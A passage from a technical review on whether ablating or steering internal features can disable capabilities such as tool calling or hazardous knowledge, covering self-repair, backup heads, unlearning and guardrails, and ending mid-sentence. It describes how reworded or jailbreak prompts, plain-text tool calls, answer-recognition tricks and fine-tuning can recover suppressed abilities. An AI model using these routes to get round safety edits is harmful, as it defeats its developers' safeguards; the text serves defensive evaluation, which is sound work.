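In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like Munigety's, in which Tom gives Mary a book. They found three attention heads, the "name movers", that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output. On average, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56. When they replaced the output of all three heads with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, this difference fell by only 5 per cent.

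After the ablation, other heads wrote the name. Wang and colleagues identified the eight with the strongest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them had closely resembled name movers, but two had copied both names equally and one had copied the subject of the sentence. A developer who looked only for components resembling the name movers would have missed some of the backups.

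Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the tool-call vector, repeated the experiment with their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

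They also developed a way to find backups. It measures the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again with the name movers already ablated, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. The best ranking computed from the intact model alone did so 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Gong, Lu and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on measures taken only in the intact model. A developer who ranks features only in the unedited model therefore can't count on finding the backups.

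Even a good list of backup heads may explain only part of the compensation. With the name movers removed, Gong, Lu and colleagues held the eight heads chosen by their method at their original outputs to stop them from responding. This reduced the logit difference by another 0.90, leaving about 1.4 of the original 2.57, and any positive difference is enough for the model to choose the right name.

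### Measuring self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. The layers of neurons near the end of the network, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

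This result depends on separating two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit. The total effect of an ablation is how much that logit changes once all the later layers have run on the altered stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

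A high value doesn't always mean that the behaviour survives. The table below uses invented numbers. Component P adds 3 to the score for opening a search call, and the rest of the network, excluding component Q, adds −0.5. The model searches whenever the total, including Q's contribution, is above zero.

| What Q adds | Total before | Total after ablating P | Self-repair | Does the model still search? |
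|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 before, 2 after | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |
| −2 before, 0 after | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | No |

If Q adds 3 throughout, the search still happens without any self-repair, because the model had more of the signal than it needed. If Q starts at −2 and rises to 0, self-repair is as high as for a true backup, but the ablation still stops the search. Self-repair is a good reason to distrust rankings of components by the effect of ablating them. But to judge whether an ablation switches off a capability, a developer has to measure the behaviour that remains.

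Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair in GPT-2, Llama and Pythia models on ordinary text. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. The rest of the network compensated for many heads in the later layers, but usually only in part, and the amount varied a great deal from token to token. For the same head, it sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than was lost, which improved the prediction. If the network restores half the lost signal on average, the ablation could therefore still have no effect on some prompts, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

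In the last layer of neurons, much of the repair often came from a few neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Also ablating the neurons found on a few prompts would therefore leave many other repairing neurons in place.

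### Opposition already present before the ablation

Words like "repair" and "backup" suggest that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly doesn't. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal in steps and measured what other components contributed at each step:

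contribution = own + γλ

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they take the value for the opposite verdict. The slope γ measures how a component's contribution changes with λ, and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on λ.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the components' contributions changed almost linearly with the strength of the signal. The contribution of a backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Many components with negative slopes oppose the verdict in the intact model, and weakening the signal weakens their opposition. The researchers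 chose components that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ among other components. They also tested only one task, with a one-word answer.

This is encouraging for a developer in one respect. A component that merely stops opposing a behaviour can't keep it going, as in the last row of the table above. But the featured components went on to support the original verdict once the researchers pushed the signal far enough past reversal, and a developer who sets an activation to zero doesn't control how far the signal moves. The strength after zeroing is

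λ = 2m / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, and m is their midpoint. Take invented activations of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false version. For the true statement, λ = 8/(−4) = −2, so zeroing reverses the signal and doubles it. For the false one, λ = 8/4 = 2, so zeroing doubles the signal it was meant to remove. Zeroing raised Gemma's call rate for a similar reason.

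Normalisation can also restore part of a lost score without any component responding. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new factor S′ is smaller and every logit grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the change for a head in the last layer:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

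Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right token has a logit of 10, the ablated head had added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalisation alone produces a self-repair of 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

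Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation. The two results are compatible, because they replaced one natural activation with another, which needn't shorten the stream. Either way, the final normalisation mainly makes an ablation's effect look smaller than it is. It multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it can't restore a tool call to first place once an ablation has put ordinary text ahead.

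Corrections between neighbouring layers are another obstacle to ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Doubling a layer's contribution strengthened the next layer's reversal. Removing the contribution sometimes caused the next layer to add something similar, mostly early in the network.

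The next layer cancelled changes along some directions almost one for one and amplified changes along others. If a developer ablates a direction that the next layer would have cancelled, that layer has nothing left to cancel, and the residual stream after it is roughly what it would have been without the ablation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest editing directions that the next layer doesn't correct, though they haven't tested this.

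### One concept, several features

A sparse autoencoder can divide one concept among several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts further. If the model's behaviour depends on the general concept, ablating the comma feature changes that behaviour only where there is a comma.

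In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its usual assistant character and the personas it can play. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give no figures, so the check suggests that ablation can fail but doesn't measure how often. They attribute the failures to feature splitting and to information at other tokens, and used positive and negative steering for their main experiments instead. Steering two features negatively at once produced some of the strongest suppression, turning an immersed character back into an assistant describing a character.

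Danilov and colleagues assume, based on measurements of other dictionaries, that a concept is split across about 2.5 features on average. If the prompts where the concept matters are divided evenly among these features, each feature is active on about 40 per cent of those prompts. Ablating one feature would then work on that 40 per cent and have no effect on the rest.

Some directions involve far more features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the direction along which activations vary most, in ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. In each model, between 38 and 106 features together reconstructed this direction, and few of them reappeared when the researchers retrained the dictionary. Unusually large activations dominate this direction, so a capability such as tool calling probably needs far fewer features.

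The same study found that ablating only some features in a group can do damage because the remaining features no longer cancel out. If two features contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of coordinates, together they give (2, 0). Subtracting the second feature leaves (1, 1), which adds activity to the second coordinate. In four models, losing this kind of cancellation seemed to account for most of the harm done by ablating the most important features. A large drop in performance may therefore come from how the dictionary divides activity into features, rather than from the loss of anything the model uses.

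### Activity outside the dictionary and at other tokens

Even a complete list of features covers only the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. If e is the reconstruction error and the decision to search reaches later layers through a direction v, subtracting features leaves the error's contribution, e·v, in place. Directional ablation removes it, but only if the developer has found v. The developer could discard e by running the model on the reconstruction alone, but this can change behaviour even before any ablation, as it did in Shportko and colleagues' experiments.

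Activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be important even when the reconstruction error is small. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions. In one model, they averaged the activations over 50 action tokens, reconstructed the average with a sparse autoencoder, and put the result back into the model. The reconstruction captured more than 95 per cent of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from grasping it or finishing the task. When a feature is subtracted instead, information that the autoencoder misses stays in the residual stream and can sustain the unwanted behaviour.

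Information can also return from other tokens. If a developer edits only the residual stream at the last token of the prompt at layer 10, the streams at the other tokens are unchanged, and an attention head at layer 15 can copy information about the question and the tool list from them back to the last token.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) shows something similar for damaged text. The researchers corrupted some of the input tokens and measured how much each position influenced the output at each layer. The corrupted positions had the most influence in the first few layers, but the clean ones did by layers 3 to 4. In a small model built for the study, disabling all eight attention heads in any one layer left accuracy close to normal on average. This evidence is indirect because the researchers damaged the text, not a feature. Ablating a feature at every token would remove its copies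 at that layer, but a later layer could still recompute it from information stored along other directions.

### Clamping features during training

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares ablation with and without further training. Enkhbayar fine-tuned small models on insecure code labelled "do not use", and the share of outputs containing such code rose from 16.7 to 76.7 per cent. He then clamped to zero, while a model generated text, four features that were more active when it produced insecure code. The rate of insecure code was still 88 per cent. After fine-tuning with the same four features clamped, the rate was 0, with a modest loss on HumanEval, a standard programming test.

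Enkhbayar attributes this to other circuits compensating for the missing features. Clamping features in a finished model leaves the weights of every other circuit unchanged. Training works backwards from the output, so training on examples of secure code adjusts any weights that make insecure code more likely, even if nobody has identified the circuit they belong to. Training would therefore remove a behaviour more thoroughly than ablating a list of features.

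The experiment is weaker evidence for compensation than the gap between 88 and 0 suggests. Amplifying the four features two- or fivefold had no significant effect either, so they may track insecure code without producing it. If so, there was nothing to compensate for. The four didn't include the study's most prominent feature, number 8684. Enkhbayar also doesn't report a model given the same final training without the clamp, so the training alone may have brought the rate to 0. Elsewhere in the study, fine-tuning on secure code without a clamp reduced the rate from 16.7 to 10 per cent. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

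### Ablating the whole set

If ablating one feature isn't enough, a developer can ablate all the features that seem to matter. This can work much better, as it did when Hoang and colleagues removed nine features for the labelling task. On a logical deduction task, their ablations lowered accuracy by up to 82.1 points. Both tasks need only a short answer, and the researchers removed the features only at the token where that answer begins.

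Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that represent whether a noun refers to a living thing. After removing the whole circuit, the researchers searched the remaining connections in each of four models and found almost nothing that could replace it. They used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients. In Gong, Lu and colleagues' experiments, this method was little better than chance at finding backup heads in the intact GPT-2, though the animacy researchers had an advantage because they removed the known circuit first. They acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

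For the name-moving task, even a list that included the backups was incomplete. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, then searched for combinations whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some combinations, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the intact model's value. A developer could repeat the search after each ablation and add to the list whatever has become important. Gong, Lu and colleagues' method makes this practical, because each candidate needs only two extra evaluations. But on other mechanisms in GPT-2, its rankings correlated only weakly with the heads' measured share of the repair, at 0.12 on average.

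Each additional ablation also risks more unintended changes to the model's other behavior. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how much removing the three name movers and eight other heads changed GPT-2's predictions on unrelated text. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| The eight further heads | Divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|
| The backups already documented | 0.09 |
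| Chosen by growth in effect | 0.14 |
| Chosen at random | 0.24 |
| Chosen by size of effect once the name movers were gone | 0.47 |

Removing the heads with the largest remaining effects did five times as much damage as removing the documented backups. Even a divergence of 0.09 is considerable for a task as narrow as choosing between two names. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right, this divergence would roughly equal the rise in prediction error. Proud and Fram set a limit of 0.05 nats for that rise.

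### Editing where the routes meet

A developer does not need to find every route if they all pass through one place, as the routes to a tool call do at the start of the reply. Editing a late layer there also leaves few layers to restore the signal. This is probably why steering stopped calls so completely in some models, even though many components contribute to the decision. Steering works when the edit comes after the routes have joined, but not so late that it mainly disrupts the output.

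Some networks have bottlenecks, layers whose loss the rest of the network can't compensate for, but others don't. When Grant and colleagues set the output of any single layer of the robot model X-VLA to zero, its success rate fell from between 88 and 99 per cent to 0 on all four groups of tasks. Because each layer is a bottleneck for every task, zeroing one can't selectively switch off a capability. SmolVLA has a separate pathway for producing movements, and zeroing a layer of that pathway reduced success only from 74.8 to 71.0 per cent on one group of tasks, though it fell from 41.2 to 19.2 per cent on the longest tasks.

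Programming and persuasion, which have no opening token to suppress, present the same difficulty. All the computation behind a working program or a good argument passes through the final layers, but so does the computation behind everything else the model writes. An edit there would have to distinguish a Perl program from a Python one, or an argument from an explanation, at every token. An edit in an earlier layer could target something more specific, but it would leave more layers after it that could restore the skill.

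## Testing the switch with reworded prompts and other answer formats

The user of a hosted model can attack a switch only through text, which determines which features are active and which parts of the network produce the answer. Developers use one set of prompts to choose which features to ablate, and a prompt unlike those may elicit the same ability through parts of the network that the ablation left intact.

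Feature subtraction then does nothing if the chosen features are inactive. Steering adds the same vector αv whatever the prompt, but it can still miss. To a first approximation, it changes the score M of an answer by

ΔM ≈ α v·∇M

where ∇M, the gradient of M with respect to the stream, depends on the prompt. If the later layers take the answer to a reworded question from directions nearly perpendicular to v, even a large push along v hardly changes the answer. This may be why Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector left most of Granite's calls in place on requests without an instruction.

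### Reworded security questions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared feature steering with edits to the weights in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The unedited model answered 37.59 per cent of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 per cent. Negative steering with a single layer 3 feature for terms about cyber threats lowered the model's score to 29.94 per cent.

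They then rewrote the questions in four ways: posing each as a hypothetical, giving the model a role to play, telling it to disregard earlier instructions, and putting the question inside a story. The steered model scored between 33 and 42 per cent on these, about as well as the unedited model did on the original wording.

Their own method changes the model's weights. It trains the model to move its activity on security text into directions belonging to unrelated features, and it penalises weight changes outside the directions of the security features. The resulting model scored 23.91 per cent on the original questions, no different from guessing, and at most 25 per cent on each of the four rewritten sets. RMU, which also edits weights, was nearly as effective.

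The steered model was badly damaged, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 56.83 to 35.79 per cent, and its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 43.75 per cent to zero. Some of the original drop on security questions was therefore probably general damage, and rewording may have got around that damage as much as around any removal of security knowledge. The comparison was also uneven, since the steering used one feature and the weight edit used 1,024. Wang, Li and colleagues gave the rewritten questions to three edited models but not to the original, so they couldn't directly measure how much of the lost accuracy came back. The experiment is good evidence that a low score on one wording can be misleading, but it doesn't show that every edit to activations is weaker than every edit to weights.

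### One failure among eight weight edits

Edits to the weights can fail in the same way. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They added worked examples, translated the questions, rewrote them as conversations or poems, removed technical terms, and put unrelated filler text before the questions.

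Seven methods held up, but ELM (erasure of language memory) did not. It had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5 to about 30 per cent, and putting one kind of filler text before the question raised it back to 57.3 per cent. That is 32.3 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, or 78 per cent of the original 41.5-point margin. Most of the other rewordings had much less effect, so a tester who tried only a few of them could easily have passed the model.

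Jang and colleagues also trained probes to read the right answer from the residual stream. The probes found nothing useful after RMU, but after ELM they could recover the answer once the filler text was in the prompt, which suggests that ELM had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. Four of the seven methods that still worked on reworded prompts (TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and a variant of RMU) had also lowered the models' general ability, and a model that is worse at everything will also do worse on reworded prompts.

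The scoring rule also accounts for part of the RMU model's low score. Only about 40 per cent of its replies consisted of a single option letter, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave every other reply the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the overall score was roughly 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31 per cent. When they instead took whichever of the four letters had the highest logit, accuracy was usually close to that of the written answers, so for most methods the answer format had little effect on measured accuracy.

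### Recognising an answer without writing it

A bigger change of format is to stop asking for the answer and ask whether a proposed answer is right. This is how Proud and Fram's two copies of Qwen3-8B, after refusing all 159 geography questions, came to pick the true answer 90.8 per cent of the time when it was among the candidates. The candidates came from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model. The researchers asked the refusing models about each candidate in turn and chose the one with the highest value of

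log p(Yes) − log p(No)

The refusing models never saw how often the weaker model had proposed each candidate, so the information must have come from their own weights.

However, an attacker would have gained nothing from the method. Over all 159 facts, including those for which the true answer was not on the list, it was right 83.7 per cent of the time, while taking the weaker model's most frequent answer was right 85.2 per cent. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters can usually name the capital of Canada. The method would help when a weak model can list the possible answers but can't choose between them, and this experiment included too few such facts to show a benefit. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while planning the study.

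They found a similar gap after unlearning with RMU. Their deepest edits, at layer 27 of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, lowered the models' scores for ranking the true completion of a sentence above false ones to between 0.47 and 0.60. Ranking the same candidates by the probability of "Yes" still selected the true answer for every fact in all eight runs. But all 24 RMU configurations they tried exceeded their limits on collateral damage, so none was a switch suitable for deployment.

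These tests use the model's internal probabilities. A user who can only send prompts would have to get the model to write "Yes" or "No", and a model trained to refuse might refuse that too. Some hosted services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so their users could come closer to what Proud and Fram did. A tester should therefore use whatever outputs the service exposes.

Recognition matters for skills as well as facts. A model that no longer writes working Perl may still find the mistake in a nearly correct program, and one that no longer writes persuasive letters may still pick the more persuasive of two drafts. A user could have a weaker, unrestricted model write drafts and use the restricted model to correct them or choose between them. The gain might be small for programs, since anyone can run a program to see if it works. Persuasiveness is harder to test, so the restricted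 model's help would be more valuable there.

### Guardrails that act only on some prompts

Damage to ordinary use limits how hard a developer can push a permanent edit. A conditional edit avoids some of this by leaving the model alone until it detects the forbidden topic. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built one for Gemma-2-2B. They chose sparse-autoencoder features that are much more active on forbidden text than on ordinary text, and for each prompt they computed

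ρ = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens)

If ρ is above a threshold, the system clamps all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text, so about one ordinary passage in twenty would trigger the edit.

The guardrail performed much better than permanent clamping. The test used 522 biology questions from WMDP that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so its starting score was 100 per cent. The guardrail lowered accuracy to 29.64 per cent, compared with 50.00 for RMU and 59.22 for an earlier method that clamps features wherever they are active. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the same way, the model still answered 99.34 per cent correctly. In the paper's own comparison, permanent clamping could also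 remove the forbidden knowledge, but only at strengths that hurt general knowledge. A developer can therefore use a much stronger edit if it is off most of the time.

These questions all had their usual wording. Muhamed and colleagues prove that thresholding ρ is the best possible test for a given rate of false alarms, assuming that prompts with a higher ρ are always more likely to be forbidden. An attacker has every reason to write prompts that violate this assumption. The detector and the edit also depend on the same features, so a wording that leaves those features inactive gets past both. Even without an attacker, an agent's prompt might never reach a threshold calibrated on short passages, because it can contain thousands of tokens of tool descriptions and past conversation, all of which count in the denominator of ρ.

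Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, did test a guardrail with hostile prompts. Theirs is a linear classifier over sparse-autoencoder features, which it applies to the reply as the model writes it as well as to the prompt. When the classifier detects forbidden material, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know." They tested it on the WMDP cybersecurity questions with two small models:

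| Accuracy on the security questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 32.81% | 32.21% |
| Guardrail | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Guardrail, any of 16 sampled replies correct | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Guardrail, any of 64 sampled replies correct | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Guardrail, reworded prompts | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rewordings included role play, disguised keywords, reordered text, worked examples and requests for only the answer. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second.

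Sixteen random guesses at a multiple-choice question would include the right option 99 per cent of the time, so the zeros mean that the guardrail almost never let an answer through. The models hadn't forgotten anything, since their weights were unchanged, but they didn't know much to begin with, as both scored only about 7 points above guessing. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the classifier recognises security questions in various forms, but it provides little evidence of how well the guardrail would hold back a model with real expertise.

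The classifier had also learned some patterns unrelated to security. One of its features responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples. As a result, the guardrail blocked some harmless textbook answers, including ones about digital signatures and simple modular arithmetic. A classifier that relies partly on style could miss forbidden content written in an unusual style, though asking for bare answers did not get any forbidden content past it in this test. The prompts came from a fixed set, and nobody adjusted them in response to what the classifier caught.

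Li, Duan and colleagues also prove a bound:

average leak ≤ ε × (largest possible leak)

Here ε is the share of forbidden cases that the classifier misses. The bound is correct, but it applies to an average, so a low ε on the test questions does not limit the worst case.

It's unclear how well such a detector would work for agentic capabilities. Cybersecurity and biology have their own vocabulary, and Perl has a distinctive syntax, so a gate could probably recognise any of them. But persuasion has no vocabulary of its own, and persuasive techniques appear in almost every ordinary reply. A gate that responded to all of them would be on nearly all the time, so it would do as much damage as a permanent edit.

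### Features that worked against new attacks

Features chosen on one set of prompts don't always fail on others. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used sparse autoencoders to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They compared the features active on the words of a harmful request when it stood alone and when a jailbreak surrounded it. They kept the features that changed consistently, then steered to undo the change:

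h′ = h + α Σ Δᵢ dᵢ

The sum covers the chosen features, and Δᵢ is the average difference between feature i's activity on the plain request and its activity on the same words inside the jailbreak. Since the Δᵢ are fixed in advance, this is ordinary steering with a constant vector, and the autoencoder only helps to choose that vector.

They chose the features using five jailbreaks, all of which wrap the request in a template. They then tested four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on those five jailbreaks and eight new ones. Six of the new ones rewrite the request completely, and another, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise the prompt over up to twenty rounds based on the target's replies. On the new attacks, the method balanced safety and usefulness better in all four models than steering with a direction computed from the raw activations. The method generally needed tens to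 hundreds of features to work well. This is the best evidence that features can capture something common to differently worded attacks.

The defence has an easier task than an ablation switch. It returns the model to a state in which it refuses, and these models had already been trained extensively to refuse such requests. It doesn't remove the knowledge behind a harmful answer. The defence also reduced successful attacks without eliminating them, and on three of the four models a method that fine-tunes the weights reached a higher peak level of safety. The defence's main drawback was that the models followed instructions less well, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. This would be a serious problem for an agent, whose usefulness depends on following a customer's instructions exactly.

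### Tool calls written as plain text

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, which a tester can measure with multiple-choice questions. For tool calling, the equivalent of rewording a question is requesting the call in another format. A customer who writes the harness can ask for the call as a line of ordinary text, so the model never needs to produce the special token that normally opens a tool call.

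Unedited models can often write tool calls as ordinary replies. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) found that small reasoning models chose tools more accurately when they read the tools as plain instructions and wrote the call as an ordinary reply than when they used their built-in call format. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports the same for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B in every category of its tool-calling test.

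The results are less uniform for larger models. *MCPVerse* (2025) compared the built-in format with tools described in the prompt, both with a small set of tools and in a harder setting:

| Model | Small set, built-in | Small set, in the prompt | Harder setting, built-in | Harder setting, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.28 | 35.55 | 62.36 | 15.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.80 | 45.79 | 32.23 | 24.92 |
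| Qwen3-235B | 44.82 | 49.66 | 53.18 | 37.99 |

With few tools, two of the three models lost little or no performance without the built-in format. Claude lost much more, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between their prompt's template and the one used in Claude's training. A customer could try other templates, so 35.55 is better treated as a minimum for Claude without the built-in format. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be more flexible.

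Strict scoring can reject usable function calls. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026), Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote the right arguments but left out the wrapper with the function's name, and the scorer marked the call wrong. A prompt that only specified the wrapper raised accuracy on 300 tasks from 58.0 to 79.3 per cent. In another comparison, a longer prompt turned 48 correct calls into failures, but 35 of those passed when the scorer accepted a different name for one field, as a harness can also be built to do.

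A call rate of zero is therefore ambiguous. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) gave translation tools to 31 models, and 14 never called them. Further tests showed that 11 models had no working call format, including two that wrote calls no parser could read. The other models that made no calls may have been able to call the tools but didn't. The researchers note that a worked example in the prompt might change this, but they didn't try one.

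As of December 2026, no published study appears to have suppressed tool calls with an internal edit and then asked the model to write them as plain text. Gong and colleagues' findings in the later layers of Qwen3-8B give some reason to expect that the model would still write them. After layer 24, where they measured the decision to call, three attention heads shift their attention to the part of the prompt that shows how to write a call. A feature at layer 34 responds to the boundaries of the tool list and raises the score of the token that opens a call. Setting this feature to its value from the matching execution prompt made the model open a call on 37.0 per cent of analysis prompts, compared with 6.5 per cent for an unrelated feature. Ablating it might suppress calls in the built-in format, but there is no reason to think it would stop the model from writing a search query in a sentence.

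An edit at layer 24 could also suppress tool calls written as plain text. The same vector suppressed calls to several kinds of tool, so it may reflect a general choice between acting and replying, which a plain-text call might also depend on. But if the harness uses a plain-text format, writing a call is also a reply, so the edit might not prevent it. To find out, a tester could give the edited and unedited models the same tasks with a plain-text format and count every output from which a tolerant parser can recover a usable call. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b already needed a different measure because it chooses between output channels and has no single token that opens a call.

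The tests of Perl removal only had the edited models write complete programs from scratch. No test had them translate a working Python program into Perl or finish a Perl program that a person had started. Either task would supply part of what the edit was meant to remove, so a model that fails from scratch might still produce working code.

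## Testing the switch with fine-tuning

Unlike rewording a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so someone who can train the model may be able to rebuild what the edit disabled. How hard that is depends first on where the developer made the edit.

Anyone who holds the weights can leave out a runtime ablation, so there is nothing for a fine-tuning test to measure. Undoing an edit to the weights takes some work. Projecting a direction v out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream stops the model from writing along v, but nothing in the weight file enforces this during fine-tuning. In plain gradient descent, the update to a matrix is proportional to g xᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to its output. The part of the update along v is proportional to v·g, which is rarely zero, so the model can start writing along v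 again after a single training step.

### Customers who train a hosted model

A provider that runs the training itself can keep the ablation on throughout. Suppose it uses directional ablation, h′ = h − (h·v)v, and let g now be the gradient with respect to h′. The gradient that reaches the layers before the edit is

g − (g·v) v

When v is ablated, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers has no component along v. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't train those layers to write more along v, and the ablation would remove anything they added there. Clamping the component along v produces the same gradient. Negative steering is weaker because it only adds a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the earlier layers can learn to cancel that constant. Under all three edits, fine-tuning can still use other directions and the layers after the edit.

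An experiment on refusals suggests that training does find such routes. Proud and Fram fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about film directors while ablating the refusal direction in all but the first of its 36 layers. They wanted refusals that an attacker couldn't remove by ablation. They then searched for directions to ablate that would stop the refusals, but these models still refused 89 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, while models given ordinary fine-tuning stopped refusing altogether. A customer who trains a hosted model on tool calls while the provider ablates the tool-call direction is in largely the same position, but wants to get around a safeguard rather than strengthen one. However, refusing is simpler than writing a program, and the ablations in the test resembled those in training, so the customer's training might not work as well.

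If the provider doesn't release the weights, it can limit how much training a customer does, test each trained model for the missing ability before serving it, and intervene in the training itself. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called Antibody, one stage of which reweights the examples during the customer's training run.

### Why a little training restores a lot

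Fine-tuning often restores an ability quickly because the edit only blocked access to it. Suppose the model gives the right answer to question i a score sᵢ, and unlearning subtracts the same amount c from each of these scores. Training on a few of the questions can then bring back the answers to all of them by reducing c. If the answers were gone from the weights, training would have to supply each one separately.

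Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this difference into a test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

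Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that are nearly independent, meaning that knowing some of them is no help in guessing the rest, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on the untrained facts must come from information that was still in the weights. They report

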